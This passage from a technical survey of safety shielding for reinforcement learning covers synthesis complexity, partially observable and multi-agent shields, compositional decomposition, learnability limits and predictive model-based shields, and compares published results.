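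In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Suppose a robot reads parcel labels of n bits each until a single final call, and the label after the call must not be one it has read before. An LTL formula of length roughly proportional to n² can express this rule. The automaton has to distinguish every possible set of labels read so far. There are 2ⁿ labels, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) sets, which is 65,536 for four-bit labels and about 4.3 billion for five-bit labels. The robot could keep the same record for five-bit labels with 32 flags. The automaton needs billions of states only because the shield's designer wants to check every case in advance.

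Synthesis from full LTL is therefore complete for doubly exponential time, a standard result. Restricting specifications to safety properties doesn't remove the problem, because the parcel rule is a safety property.

GR(1), the fragment that RepairRL uses, needs much less computation because it avoids turning a complicated formula into an automaton. Its original synthesis algorithm takes time proportional to at most N³, where N is the number of states. But the states include any memory that the rules refer to. To write the parcel rule in GR(1), a designer would declare the 32 flags as variables, which would multiply N by 4.3 billion. Even 30 true-or-false variables give an N of about 10⁹ and a worst case of about 10²⁷ operations, although solvers that work on compressed sets of states often finish far sooner.

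### What the agent cannot see

So far the shield has had access to the agent's exact state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, that several states can produce. The shield then has to track the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in, and allow only actions that are safe in every one of those states.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), the new support after an action a and an observation z contains every state in which z is possible and that a can lead to from some state in the old support. This update uses only the graph, so the designer doesn't have to know any probabilities. But any non-empty set of states could be a support, so 20 states give 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible supports. The number of states also grows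 exponentially with the number of variables, so ten true-or-false variables make 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ possible supports.

Good sensors sharply reduce the number of possible supports. If each of the 20 states has one fixed observation, and four different observations cover five states each, only 4 × (2⁵ − 1) = 124 supports remain possible after an observation. Bad sensors leave more supports possible, as the computing times reported by Carr and colleagues suggest. In their Obstacle environment, an agent crosses a grid without knowing where it started and observes only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither, so nearly all the cells look alike.

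| Environment | States | Time for one undivided shield |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 second |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 seconds |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 grid | 257 | 6,314 seconds |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Timed out |
| Evade, smaller grid | 10,368 | 1,510 seconds |
| Evade, larger grid | 16,391 | Timed out |

In Evade, the agent flees from a faster robot and has a limited view, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. The same software handled Evade's 10,368 states in a quarter of the time it took for 257 states in Obstacle. The worst-case count also overstates the work for small cases. The 37 states of the smallest grid have about 137 billion possible supports, and a program that finished in one second can't have checked them one by one.

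This version of the problem, in which the agent must avoid bad states with certainty, is still decidable, though EXPTIME-complete. Limiting risk is harder. Whether an action keeps the risk below 5% depends on how likely each state in the support is, and there are infinitely many ways to spread probability over even two states. Without a time limit the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. With a time limit the problem is finite but can still be very large. Four actions and three observations allow 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, different histories over 20 steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a designer can settle for a conservative shield, which allows only some of the safe actions.

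### Several agents

The state of a group combines the states of its members, so each added agent multiplies the number of possible states. Brorholt and colleagues use a line of cars, each following the one in front. Once a second, every car except the leader chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, and every gap between cars must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

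If speeds change in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, there are 16 possible speeds and about 200 possible gaps. Two cars then have 16² × 200 ≈ 51,000 states, three have about 160 million, and ten have about 6 × 10³². The number of actions also multiplies, since the nine followers in a line of ten can combine their accelerations in 3⁹ = 19,683 ways.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single shield for three cars. They stopped the program after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% done. At a steady pace it would have taken more than 400 hours. After they cut the largest permitted gap to 50 metres, which left about a sixteenth of the states, the program finished in 78 minutes.

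A single shield also requires all the agents to pool their observations at every step. If they can't communicate, each agent has to act on its own observations, and their strategies must still work together. An agent's correct action may depend on what another has seen, which it can only infer from its own past, and there is no general limit on how much of that past matters. Whether suitable strategies exist is undecidable for LTL requirements, even with two agents.

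Limiting each agent's memory makes the search finite again, but it may miss solutions that require more memory. The search can also still be too large to be practical. A single car that picks one of three accelerations in each of 51,000 situations has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible strategies.

### Continuous motion

Physical systems have continuous positions and speeds, which must be divided into cells to build a finite graph. For the proof to hold, the graph must include every cell the system could move to from at least one point in the current cell. If the cells are too large, this requirement makes safe systems look dangerous.

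Suppose the temperature in a tank must stay at or above 0 degrees and below 2. Each minute, it rises by 0.3 degrees if the heater is on and falls by 0.3 degrees if the heater is off. If a single cell covers the whole range, heating could bring the temperature to almost 2.3 degrees and cooling could bring it to −0.3. The algorithm therefore marks the cell as dangerous and finds no shield, although the tank is easy to control. If the range is split at 1 degree into two cells, the algorithm finds a shield, because heating in the lower cell leads to between 0.3 and 1.3 degrees and cooling in the upper cell leads to between 0.7 and 1.7.

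Halving the cell width solved the problem here and added one cell. Halving it along every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 16 in four dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. The number of transitions per cell also grows with the dimension. A cell that moves without changing shape can overlap two cells in one dimension, four in two and up to 1,024 in ten. The memory estimate above used four outcomes per action.

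Another approach avoids the grid by calculating the reachable set, a region that contains every state the system could be in over the next few steps. The amount of computation then depends on how the program represents the region. A box in 348 dimensions has 696 faces but about 6 × 10¹⁰⁴ corners, so a program could list the faces but not the corners. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions a method based on zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding line segments together. A program can calculate how a linear model transforms a zonotope using ordinary matrix arithmetic. Nonlinear motion bends the region, so the program has to enlarge it to guarantee that it covers every possible state. Over many steps, the enlarged region may reach an obstacle that the real system would miss, and the shield then blocks a harmless action.

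Local linear models handle nonlinear motion by dividing the space into patches and fitting a separate model in each. Even one cut per dimension gives 16 patches in four dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Looking ahead increases the number of cases further, because a run can pass from patch to patch. Over five steps, there are up to 16⁵, or about a million, possible sequences of patches in four dimensions, and about 10¹⁵ in ten.

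Estimates of where patchworks stop being practical vary. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at about ten dimensions, but it also describes existing predictive shields as limited to dimensions "in the tens". *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues) reports that earlier symbolic shields often handled four variables or fewer. Both papers propose replacements for patchworks, so their figures are best treated as rough guides.

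### What finite experience cannot settle

An agent without a model faces a limit on learning as well as on computation. The usual standard for a learning guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires the algorithm to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions.

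Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable to this standard in every environment if and only if it is finitary, meaning that it is decided within a fixed number of steps.

Their proof uses two environments, which we can picture as rooms with two buttons each. Each press of one button opens the door to the goal with probability p, and each press of the other opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. The two environments differ only in which button is which. The agent can restart as often as it likes during training, and its task is to reach the goal eventually.

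Until a press has some effect, the buttons look identical. The chance that N presses have no effect is (1 − p)^N, and the agent then has to guess. Whatever its method of guessing, it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two environments. Its chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)^N, which must not exceed δ. Solving for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the agent must press at least 22 times if p is 0.1, about 2,300 times if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million times if p is one in a million. Since it doesn't know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. The same problem arises for the safety rule "never fall through the trapdoor". Yang and colleagues also ran several existing LTL learning algorithms in this environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

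*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves the negative result for safety specifications and traces it to a lack of robustness. A policy that is optimal in an almost correct model can be useless in the real environment. Suppose an agent stands on a ledge that may have a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing at each step. Under a discounted reward with γ = 0.99, the next few hundred steps account for nearly all the value, so the possible flaw changes the value of standing there by about one part in 10,000. Under the rule "never fall", which has no time limit, the same flaw changes the probability of success from 1 to 0. An agent would need an enormous amount of experience to tell a sound ledge from a flawed one.

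One way around the theorem is to add a deadline, which makes a formula finitary. "Avoid the wall for 1,000 steps" is therefore learnable, as are SpectRL tasks in episodes with a step limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a broader condition, computable continuity. Roughly, an objective is continuous if two runs that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value, as they do under discounting. "Never fall" isn't continuous, because two runs can agree for a million steps before one of them falls.

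Prior knowledge of the environment also helps. Yang and colleagues point to earlier algorithms that obtain a guarantee for the full problem when the user supplies the smallest transition probability. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses the recurrence time T. Under any fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε, under any memoryless policy.

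Their algorithm treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led straight to success. This draws the agent towards the unknown parts of the environment until it has measured everything its current policy can reach in T steps. The number of samples is polynomial in T, but T itself can be huge. Perez and colleagues bound it in terms of the number of states n and the smallest transition probability p_min:

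T ≤ 2n · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minⁿ)

With ε and p_min both at 0.1, the bound is about 3 million steps for five states and 600 billion for ten. In many environments T is far smaller than the bound, but a user who knows only p_min can't rely on that.

A strict shield avoids the learning limit if the designer already knows which transitions are possible, because computing the shield doesn't require their probabilities. A shield built purely from data is still subject to the limit. For example, an action with a 0.3% chance of causing a disaster each time it is tried has about a 5% chance of causing none in 1,000 trials, and the model would then classify it as safe.

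### Costs paid once and costs paid at every step

Most of the computation for an exact shield happens once, before training, such as the 78 minutes for three cars or the 6,314 seconds for the 257-state grid. During a run, the shield only looks up the current state in a table. Under partial observation, it also updates the belief support, which for 401 states takes at most 401² ≈ 160,000 checks per step. The long computation has to be repeated whenever the model or the rule changes, which is why RepairRL has to pause the agent while it computes a new shield.

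Methods that examine only the current situation spread the computation over the run. RAMPS, the predictive shield of Ambadkar and colleagues, solves a small optimisation problem before each action, which takes between 0.23 and 0.40 milliseconds on average. At 0.40 milliseconds, a million steps take 400 seconds, less than the one-off computation for the 101-state grid. A robot that makes 100 decisions per second has ten milliseconds for each, far more than the average requires, but the slowest step matters more for a physical robot. A step-by-step method may also reach a state from which it finds no safe action, whereas an exact shield shows before the first run whether the agent can stay safe from its starting state.

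### The sizes that published methods have handled

| Method | Largest size | What the size refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues, 2018 | 269,426 models | Separate ten-step calculations for Pac-Man with four ghosts, about 5.5 hours in total |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2024, one shield for the group | 3 cars | Joint states, with gaps of up to 50 metres; 78 minutes |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2024, one small shield reused for every follower | 10 cars | Copies of a shield that took 6.5 seconds to compute |
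| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2025 | Over 100,000 states | Fully visible states with known probabilities |
| Carr and colleagues, 2025, undivided shield | 10,368 states | Partly hidden states; 1,510 seconds |
| Carr and colleagues, 2025, divided shield | 14,501 states | Partly hidden states in a sub-model; 9,601 seconds |
| Heck and colleagues, 2026 | 87,000 states | Fully visible states; less than a second for the minimal risks |
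| Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026 | 348 dimensions | Continuous variables in a learned model; under half a millisecond per step on average |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A model with 100,000 states is equivalent to five variables with ten values each. The 348 dimensions in RAMPS are the length of the list of numbers that describes one state. RAMPS looks a few steps ahead from one state at a time, so it never goes through 10³⁴⁸ cells. The result for ten cars uses nine copies of a shield for one car and the car in front. That shield has about 51,000 states on the count above, so the result involves a smaller computation than the one for three cars.

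Even comparing state counts can be misleading. Among the POMDPs, Obstacle timed out with 401 states, while Evade finished with 10,368. The results also cover different lengths of time, from ten steps for Jansen and colleagues to runs of any length for Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

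## Splitting one shield into several smaller ones

When a system has loosely connected parts, a designer can compute a small shield for each part and combine the shields while the system runs. For example, an agent in one corner of a large grid can't fall into a trap in the opposite corner within its next few moves, but computing a single shield requires handling both corners together. Similarly, in a line of cars, each driver mostly needs to watch the car in front. The combined shields can keep the guarantee of a single shield, but the conditions for this depend on whether the parts are regions of one agent's environment or separate agents.

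### One shield for a partly hidden environment

Carr, Junges and colleagues built the baseline, an undivided shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). The shield tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in, and allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is winning. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) defines a belief support as winning if some policy starting from it reaches the target with probability 1 and reaches a bad state with probability 0. Whether such a policy exists depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are.

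The definition includes the target because a shield that only avoids bad states can let the agent into a dead end. Including the target requires a more accurate model. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model can contain transitions that never happen in reality, since they just make the shield more cautious. But a strategy for reaching the target might rely on one of those transitions, so the model must contain exactly the real ones.

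The experiments used six environments with 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took less than three minutes to compute. With the learning algorithm REINFORCE, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes on average, and shielded agents never did. In the Obstacle grid, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. The shield made less difference in Evade, where a random agent reached the escape door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

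### Dividing the model

Carr and colleagues' 2025 compositional method splits this shield by location. Their example is an 8 × 8 version of Obstacle with four possible starting cells and five traps. The agent moves one or two cells at a time.

1. The designer divides the states into pieces, in this case the four quadrants of the grid.
2. The program adds to each piece every state that the agent could reach from it in one step. In Obstacle, this gives each quadrant a border two cells wide. In the piece's own model, an agent that enters the border stays there forever, because the neighbouring piece covers what happens next.
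3. Each piece gets its own rule. The agent must avoid every bad state in the piece and its border. If the piece contains the exit, the agent must also reach the exit. Otherwise it must reach the border with a piece that lies on the way there.
4. The program computes a shield for each piece. It can do this in parallel.
5. During a run, the program tracks the full belief support and gives each shield the part that lies in its piece. The agent may take only the actions that all of these shields allow.

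Suppose the agent might be in cell x in the top-left quadrant or cell y in the top-right quadrant. There is a trap south of x and another east of y. The top-left shield blocks south and the top-right shield blocks east, so the agent can go north or west.

The 20 × 20 version of Obstacle has 401 states, and each piece has 145. The smaller number matches a 10 × 10 quadrant with a two-cell border on its two inner sides (12 × 12 = 144), plus one extra state. The upper limit on the number of belief supports therefore falls from about 2⁴⁰¹ for the whole grid to about 2¹⁴⁵ for each piece.

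### When the pieces are safe together

Carr and colleagues prove that the combined shield never allows an action that could lead to a bad state, provided that three conditions hold:

- Every state belongs to at least one piece.
- The starting states of each piece include every state in it where the agent could really start.
- The local belief supports together contain every state the agent might be in. Cutting up the full belief support, as in step 5, ensures this.

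The proof is by induction on the steps. Suppose that no state in the current belief support is bad and the agent takes an action that all the shields allow. Each state s in the belief support belongs to some piece. Because of the border, that piece's model includes every state the action could lead to from s, and the piece's shield has ruled out the bad ones. The next belief support therefore contains no bad state either.

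This shows that every allowed action is safe, but not that the agent always has an allowed action. Suppose the first cell across a border is a slope, where every move ends in a pit. The slope isn't a bad state, so the shield on the near side lets the agent step onto it, and the shield on the far side then allows no action.

The rule about reaching the target should expose this problem before the agent runs. Carr and colleagues put all the possible entry states into the starting belief support of the next piece. A winning strategy must win from every state in that set, so if no strategy can win from one of them, the program finds no strategy for the piece. The designer could then mark the slope as bad in the first piece and recompute its shield. For an agent that always sees its exact state and only has to avoid bad states, repeating this until nothing changes would give the same safe region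 as an undivided shield.

Uncertainty about which piece the agent is in can cause a conflict that this check misses. Suppose the agent might be at x, where the only safe move is east, or at y, in another piece, where the only safe move is west. The two local shields then have no allowed action in common. An undivided shield would have blocked the earlier move that led to this uncertainty, but no local shield covers both x and y. Carr and colleagues don't discuss this case or report how often an agent had no action left.

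### How much larger the models became

Carr and colleagues state that their method can shield environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. They stopped any computation that ran longer than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). The table compares the largest models of published size that each method finished.

| Environment | One undivided shield | Divided shield | Growth in states |
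|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states, 6,314 seconds | 401 states, 1,605 seconds | 1.6 times |
| Refuel | 1,201 states, 816 seconds | 4,609 states, 860 seconds | 3.8 times |
| Evade | 10,368 states, 1,510 seconds | 16,391 states, 1,609 seconds | 1.6 times |
| Intercept | 9,690 states, 1,861 seconds | 49,235 states, 4,601 seconds | 5.1 times |

None of these is close to a hundredfold increase. The method also handled Evade on a 16 × 16 grid in 9,601 seconds, but the size of the whole model is missing from the results. This grid has 65,536 pairs of positions for the agent and the robot that chases it. The smaller Evade grids have between 1.6 and 3.3 states per pair, so the whole model probably has 100,000 to 200,000 states, or 10 to 20 times as many as the largest undivided model.

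The claim is more accurate for computing time. On the largest Refuel model, computing the divided shield took 860 seconds, while the undivided computation had not finished after 100,000, so dividing the shield was at least 116 times faster. On the largest models that both methods finished, it was four to seven times faster. On the 37-state grid it was slower, taking two seconds instead of one.

Agents trained with divided shields never broke the safety rule. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with an undivided shield, and both reached 95% afterwards. Unshielded agents reached 40%. The published violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2022, even though the 2022 counts were averages over six environments instead of four, so they probably aren't new measurements.

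The researchers chose all the divisions by hand. In Evade and Intercept, they made one piece for each of the 16 combinations of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's quadrant. They suggest that software could find divisions by looking for regions with few transitions between them, but they haven't tested this.

### One shield per agent

In the multi-agent method of Brorholt and colleagues, each agent has its own shield, which uses only the variables that agent can observe. The agents don't exchange messages during a run, so they have to divide responsibility for safety in advance through assumptions about each other.

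Suppose two cars, A and B, wait at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each can wait or go, neither can see the other, and they crash if both go at once. A designer computes A's shield on the assumption that B's shield will prevent any crash. This removes every run with a crash from A's model, so going is always safe in the model and A's shield allows it. The designer then computes B's shield on the assumption that A's shield will prevent any crash, and gets the same result. Both cars can now go at once and crash. Each shield was computed correctly under its assumption, but both assumptions are false because neither shield prevents the crash.

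Brorholt and colleagues prevent this by putting the agents in order. Each agent's shield can rely only on what the agents before it guarantee. If A comes first, its shield has to block A from going, because B might go at any time. B's shield can then rely on A staying put, so B can cross.

This is safe, but A never gets across. If both cars have a clock and can cross in under a minute, the designer can choose a more useful guarantee, that A enters the bridge only at the start of an even-numbered minute. A can keep this guarantee whatever B does, so B's shield relies on it and lets B enter only at the start of an odd-numbered minute. Both cars then cross safely without communicating.

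The proof takes the agents in the same order. Agent 1's shield works however the other agents behave, so agent 1's guarantee holds once the shield is in place. Agent 2's shield works whenever agent 1's guarantee holds, so agent 2's guarantee holds too, and the same argument covers each remaining agent in turn. Together, the guarantees must imply the safety rule for the whole group. Each local shield must also treat a view as unsafe if any state of the whole system that fits the view is unsafe. In the bridge example, "I am on the bridge" fits both a safe crossing and a crash, so it counts as unsafe unless an earlier guarantee rules out the crash.

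The researchers number the cars in the line from the back. Car 1 has no car behind it, so its shield can keep a safe gap to car 2 without any assumptions. Car 2 can control its gap to car 3, but it can't stop car 1 from running into it. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, and car 2 may then be unable to keep its gap to car 3. A shield for car 2 therefore exists only under the assumption that car 1 never hits it. The same reasoning applies to each car further up the line.

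For three cars with gaps of up to 50 metres, the separate shields took three seconds to compute, compared with 78 minutes for the single shield. Every follower has the same task, so in the ten-car test they could all use copies of one shield.

The second test was a chemical plant with ten storage units that feed each other and two consumers. Each unit's agent sees only a timer and its own volume. It can open or close three inflows but can't stop the outflow. No unit may overflow, and units 9 and 10 must never run empty. Unit 9 can't avoid running empty by itself, because its outside supplier delivers less than the consumer may demand. The researchers therefore added a guarantee that no unit runs empty. Units 1 to 3 can keep this guarantee on their own, and the later units rely on those that supply them. Computing the shields took less than a second, although the ten agents have over a billion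 joint actions.

Brorholt and colleagues choose the guarantees by hand, which they call "an art". For the cars and the plant, the guarantees are close to the original safety rule. A designer with a less regular system may have to search for suitable guarantees, and they suggest trying a genetic algorithm.

### Local shields that forbid too much

Local shields can be stricter than necessary because each one has to prepare for situations that the others would prevent. Brorholt and colleagues accept that a single shield may permit more behaviour and allow better policies, but they argue that it requires constant communication and often can't be computed at all. They also report that the smaller learning problems led to better results. With the same shields in place, they compared training the agents one after another with training one policy to control all of them. In the ten-car test, where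 a lower cost means smaller gaps, the separately trained agents reached a cost of 26,435. The joint policy did little better than random driving, which had a cost of 71,871.

An unshielded method called MAPPO found a policy with a lower cost, 16,854. If the cost adds up the gaps of all nine followers over 100 seconds, the average gap was about 19 metres, compared with 29 metres for the shielded cars. But the MAPPO cars drove so close together that they risked crashing, so the ten-metre difference overstates how much performance was lost to shielding. In the plant, the shielded agents trained one after another had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO agents.

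Brorholt and colleagues' theorem applies only if the local shields allow at least one joint action. This condition is easier to meet with several agents than with one agent in a divided environment. Each car's shield restricts only that car's acceleration, so if every car has an allowed acceleration and the cars can choose independently, their choices form an allowed joint action. In a divided grid, all the shields restrict the same agent's move, so they can conflict.

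Designers can also remove an overcautious shield after training. Carr and colleagues tried this in 2022 with their undivided shield. Switching it off suddenly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. Phasing it out gradually led to 27 and 5, and the agents kept most of what they had learned. Removing the shield gives up the guarantee, so it makes sense only where violations do little harm.

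### Computing less

A designer can also save work without dividing the system. An online shield does its computation while the agent runs instead of in advance. Before each decision, it builds the part of the model that the agent could reach within the next few steps, calculates the risk of each action there and blocks the risky ones. It therefore does no computation for states that the agent never approaches.

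Jansen and colleagues' ten-step Pac-Man calculations took about 0.07 seconds each. A program that did one calculation per ghost before each move would need about 0.3 seconds for four ghosts. That is fast enough for a slow game but too slow for a robot that makes 100 decisions per second.

The limited horizon weakens the guarantee. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop. If a stationary car is 95 metres ahead, a crash is already unavoidable, but it won't happen for almost eight seconds if the driver brakes at once. A shield with a five-second horizon would not detect the danger. Brorholt and colleagues make the same objection to an existing multi-agent method, which merges the shields of nearby agents and guarantees safety only for a fixed number of steps ahead.

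Verification-guided shielding reduces the time spent checking actions. Some shields, especially those for rules about real-valued quantities, must solve a logical problem every time they check an action. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a shield made an agent's runs 31 to 40 times slower in a simple navigation task, even though it changed at most 11% of the actions.

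The method looks for situations in which the trained policy is safe without the shield. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and labels each probably safe or unsafe. A second program, Marabou, tries to prove that the policy behaves correctly throughout each region labeled safe. Regions where the proof fails move to the unsafe group, and a clustering step merges the roughly 60,000 unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. The shield then runs only when the agent's input falls in one of these merged regions.

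For one of the five policies tested, the shield was active 28.6% of the time, and the slowdown fell from 40 times to 14.1 times. The proofs took about two hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, and any further training means redoing them. They seem worth having, because all five policies completed 100 trial runs without a collision, yet the verifier found inputs for which each would behave unsafely. In a second, more realistic robot task, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, but Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs there, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

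For continuous systems, a change of coordinates can make a coarse grid sufficient. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point circling a round obstacle. On a grid of square cells, the circular path cuts across the corners of cells, so nearly every cell seems to lead to one that touches the obstacle, and the algorithm marks all the cells as dangerous. If the grid instead uses the angle and the distance from the centre, the point stays in its own ring of cells because its distance never changes, and the algorithm marks only the obstacle as dangerous.

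To find where a cell leads, the program converts it to the original coordinates, simulates one step there and converts the result back. The researchers prove that the resulting shield is safe in the original system if the program finds every cell that the step could reach. Their implementation relies on sampling, which could miss a cell.

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a paper about a tool for computing compact shields, applies the idea to a bouncing ball by replacing the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant in free flight. The computation took five seconds and produced a 1,300-cell shield, which the tool could compress to 79 regions. Someone still has to find suitable coordinates. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues used their knowledge of the system in two of their three case studies and a heuristic search in the third.

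Decision trees compress a shield after a program has computed it. A tree replaces the long table of allowed actions with a series of questions, such as whether the car in front is less than five metres away. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses several trees so that people can follow the shield's decisions. The top tree sorts states into four groups: safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are too risky) and unsafe (the violation has already happened). A smaller tree for each critical or dangerous group gives the allowed actions. If a user asks why the shield blocks an action, the program lists the most likely runs from that action to a violation until their combined probability reaches the risk threshold.

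In a three-lane highway simulation, a single tree with 555 nodes could replace the shield's table of 232,216 entries. In the layered version, the top tree had 57 nodes and the smaller trees averaged 45, so a user has to look at only about 100 nodes to understand a decision. The layered version could still be larger overall, since twelve smaller trees of average size would bring its total above 555 nodes. The trees reproduce the shield exactly, so they keep its guarantee, but they don't help when a shield is too large to compute. Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

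### Systems that don't divide well

Splitting a shield works best when the parts affect each other rarely or in only one direction. On a circular road, every car has another car behind it, so no car can come first in the order, as the argument for cars in a straight line requires. A designer would have to find a guarantee that at least one car can keep without help from the others.

Shields for separate dangers can also easily conflict. Suppose a rover is low on fuel and the only station is to the west, where another vehicle blocks the way. A fuel shield would allow only the move west, which a collision shield would forbid. Carr and colleagues mention that fuel and collisions could be handled separately, but their safety proof covers divisions of the state space, in which each piece keeps all the variables. The Pac-Man shield of Jansen and colleagues, which treated each ghost separately,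 had a similar weakness.

Poor sensors cause trouble when the agent could be in any of many pieces, since the local shield for each one then restricts its next move. Brorholt and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which assigns shields to areas instead of agents, saves little once many agents meet in the same area. In a robot arm, the position of the gripper depends on all the joints before it, so a shield for one joint can't determine whether the gripper will hit something. The designer could give each joint a very cautious limit, but the arm might then be unable to do its job.

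## Learning the model and adding a margin for its errors

For systems that don't divide well, such as the robot arm, a designer can keep the variables together and do without an exact model or an advance check of whether every state is safe. Instead, a program learns an approximate model from recorded movements and uses it to predict the next few steps from the current state. The program keeps the agent far enough from danger to allow for errors in these predictions.

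The reasons for this trade are mostly practical. An exact shield needs a complete list of transitions, which nobody has for a running robot. Predicting from one state at a time also avoids the huge grids. The model can be learned from a modest amount of data, so the shield can start early in training. However, the proof covers the real robot only while the model's errors stay within the margin, and usually only for a few steps ahead.

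### A plan for stopping

The first method to move away from precomputed shields still needed an exact model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) assumes known, deterministic dynamics and switches between the learned policy and a backup policy while the agent runs.

A cart on a track shows why a backup policy helps. Its position is p, its velocity is v, and the agent chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1. At each step,

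p′ = p + 0.1v

v′ = v + 0.1u

and there is a wall at p = 1. Suppose the cart is at 0.9 with a velocity of 0.8. Its next position is 0.98 whatever the agent does, so a shield that checks one step ahead allows every action. One step later the cart hits the wall, because even under full braking it would reach 0.98 + 0.07 = 1.05. Stopping from a velocity of 0.8 takes eight steps of full braking, during which the cart covers 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.7 + … + 0.1) = 0.36. At that velocity, the last position from which it can stop in time is therefore 0.64.

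Model predictive shielding (MPS) simulates the agent's proposed action, followed by the backup policy from the resulting state. If the cart comes to rest before the wall, that state is recoverable and the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the idea to random disturbances and builds the backup policy from two parts. A recovery policy brings the system close to an equilibrium, such as standing still, and a simple feedback controller keeps it there. Because the simulated run ends at rest, a system that passes the check can stay safe indefinitely after the simulated period.

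Bastani points out that the recovery policy can be any policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning. A bad recovery policy makes the shield overcautious. If a car could steer around an obstacle but its backup policy only brakes, MPS will brake.

Safety is still hard to enforce because the dynamics are usually unknown and a running robot may have no simple way to stop mid-stride. SPICE (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2023) addresses the unknown dynamics by learning linear models from data. It then works backwards from the safety rule to find which actions satisfy it over the next few steps. VELM (Wang and Zhu, 2024) uses a learned model to calculate which states the system could reach, in order to verify behaviour over a longer horizon.

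Neither SPICE nor VELM did well when Ambadkar and colleagues tested them on four tasks with simulated walking and running robots. SPICE with its original model failed on all four. VELM exceeded 1,000 safety violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps, as did the method in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Ambadkar and colleagues developed a competing method, however, and may have tuned it more carefully.

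### One linear model in more dimensions

That competing method is RAMPS. The same group also built SPARKD, and both tools replace the patchwork of local models with a single linear model for the whole state space:

z′ = Az + Ba

Here z is the state, a is the action, and A and B are matrices fitted to the data. RAMPS also adds a constant offset. A linear model of the raw state is often inaccurate. For example, doubling a pendulum's angle doesn't double the torque from gravity. SPARKD and one version of RAMPS therefore add coordinates in which the motion is closer to linear, an idea from Koopman operator theory.

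Extra coordinates can make a nonlinear rule linear. Suppose x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x². The second rule is not linear. But if the program also tracks w = x², then w′ = 0.81w and y′ = 0.5y + w, so x, y and w together follow an exactly linear rule.

Most systems would need infinitely many extra coordinates for an exact match, so SPARKD uses a neural network to learn a finite number that give an approximate one. Its training penalizes prediction errors over several steps, with less weight on the later ones. The lifted state keeps the original variables alongside the new ones, so a speed limit is still a simple inequality. The model doesn't encode any safety rule, so a designer can change the limit without retraining the model.

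Actions make the lift harder. If the first rule in the example becomes x′ = 0.9x + u, then w′ = 0.81w + 1.8xu + u², which is not linear in the action u. SPARKD still assumes that actions enter linearly, which keeps the later optimisation simple, and relies on the error margin to cover the difference. Ambadkar and colleagues support the approach with a theorem that finite approximations converge to the true Koopman operator as the number of coordinates grows. But the theorem concerns systems without actions and gives no rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to determine how large the error is for a particular network.

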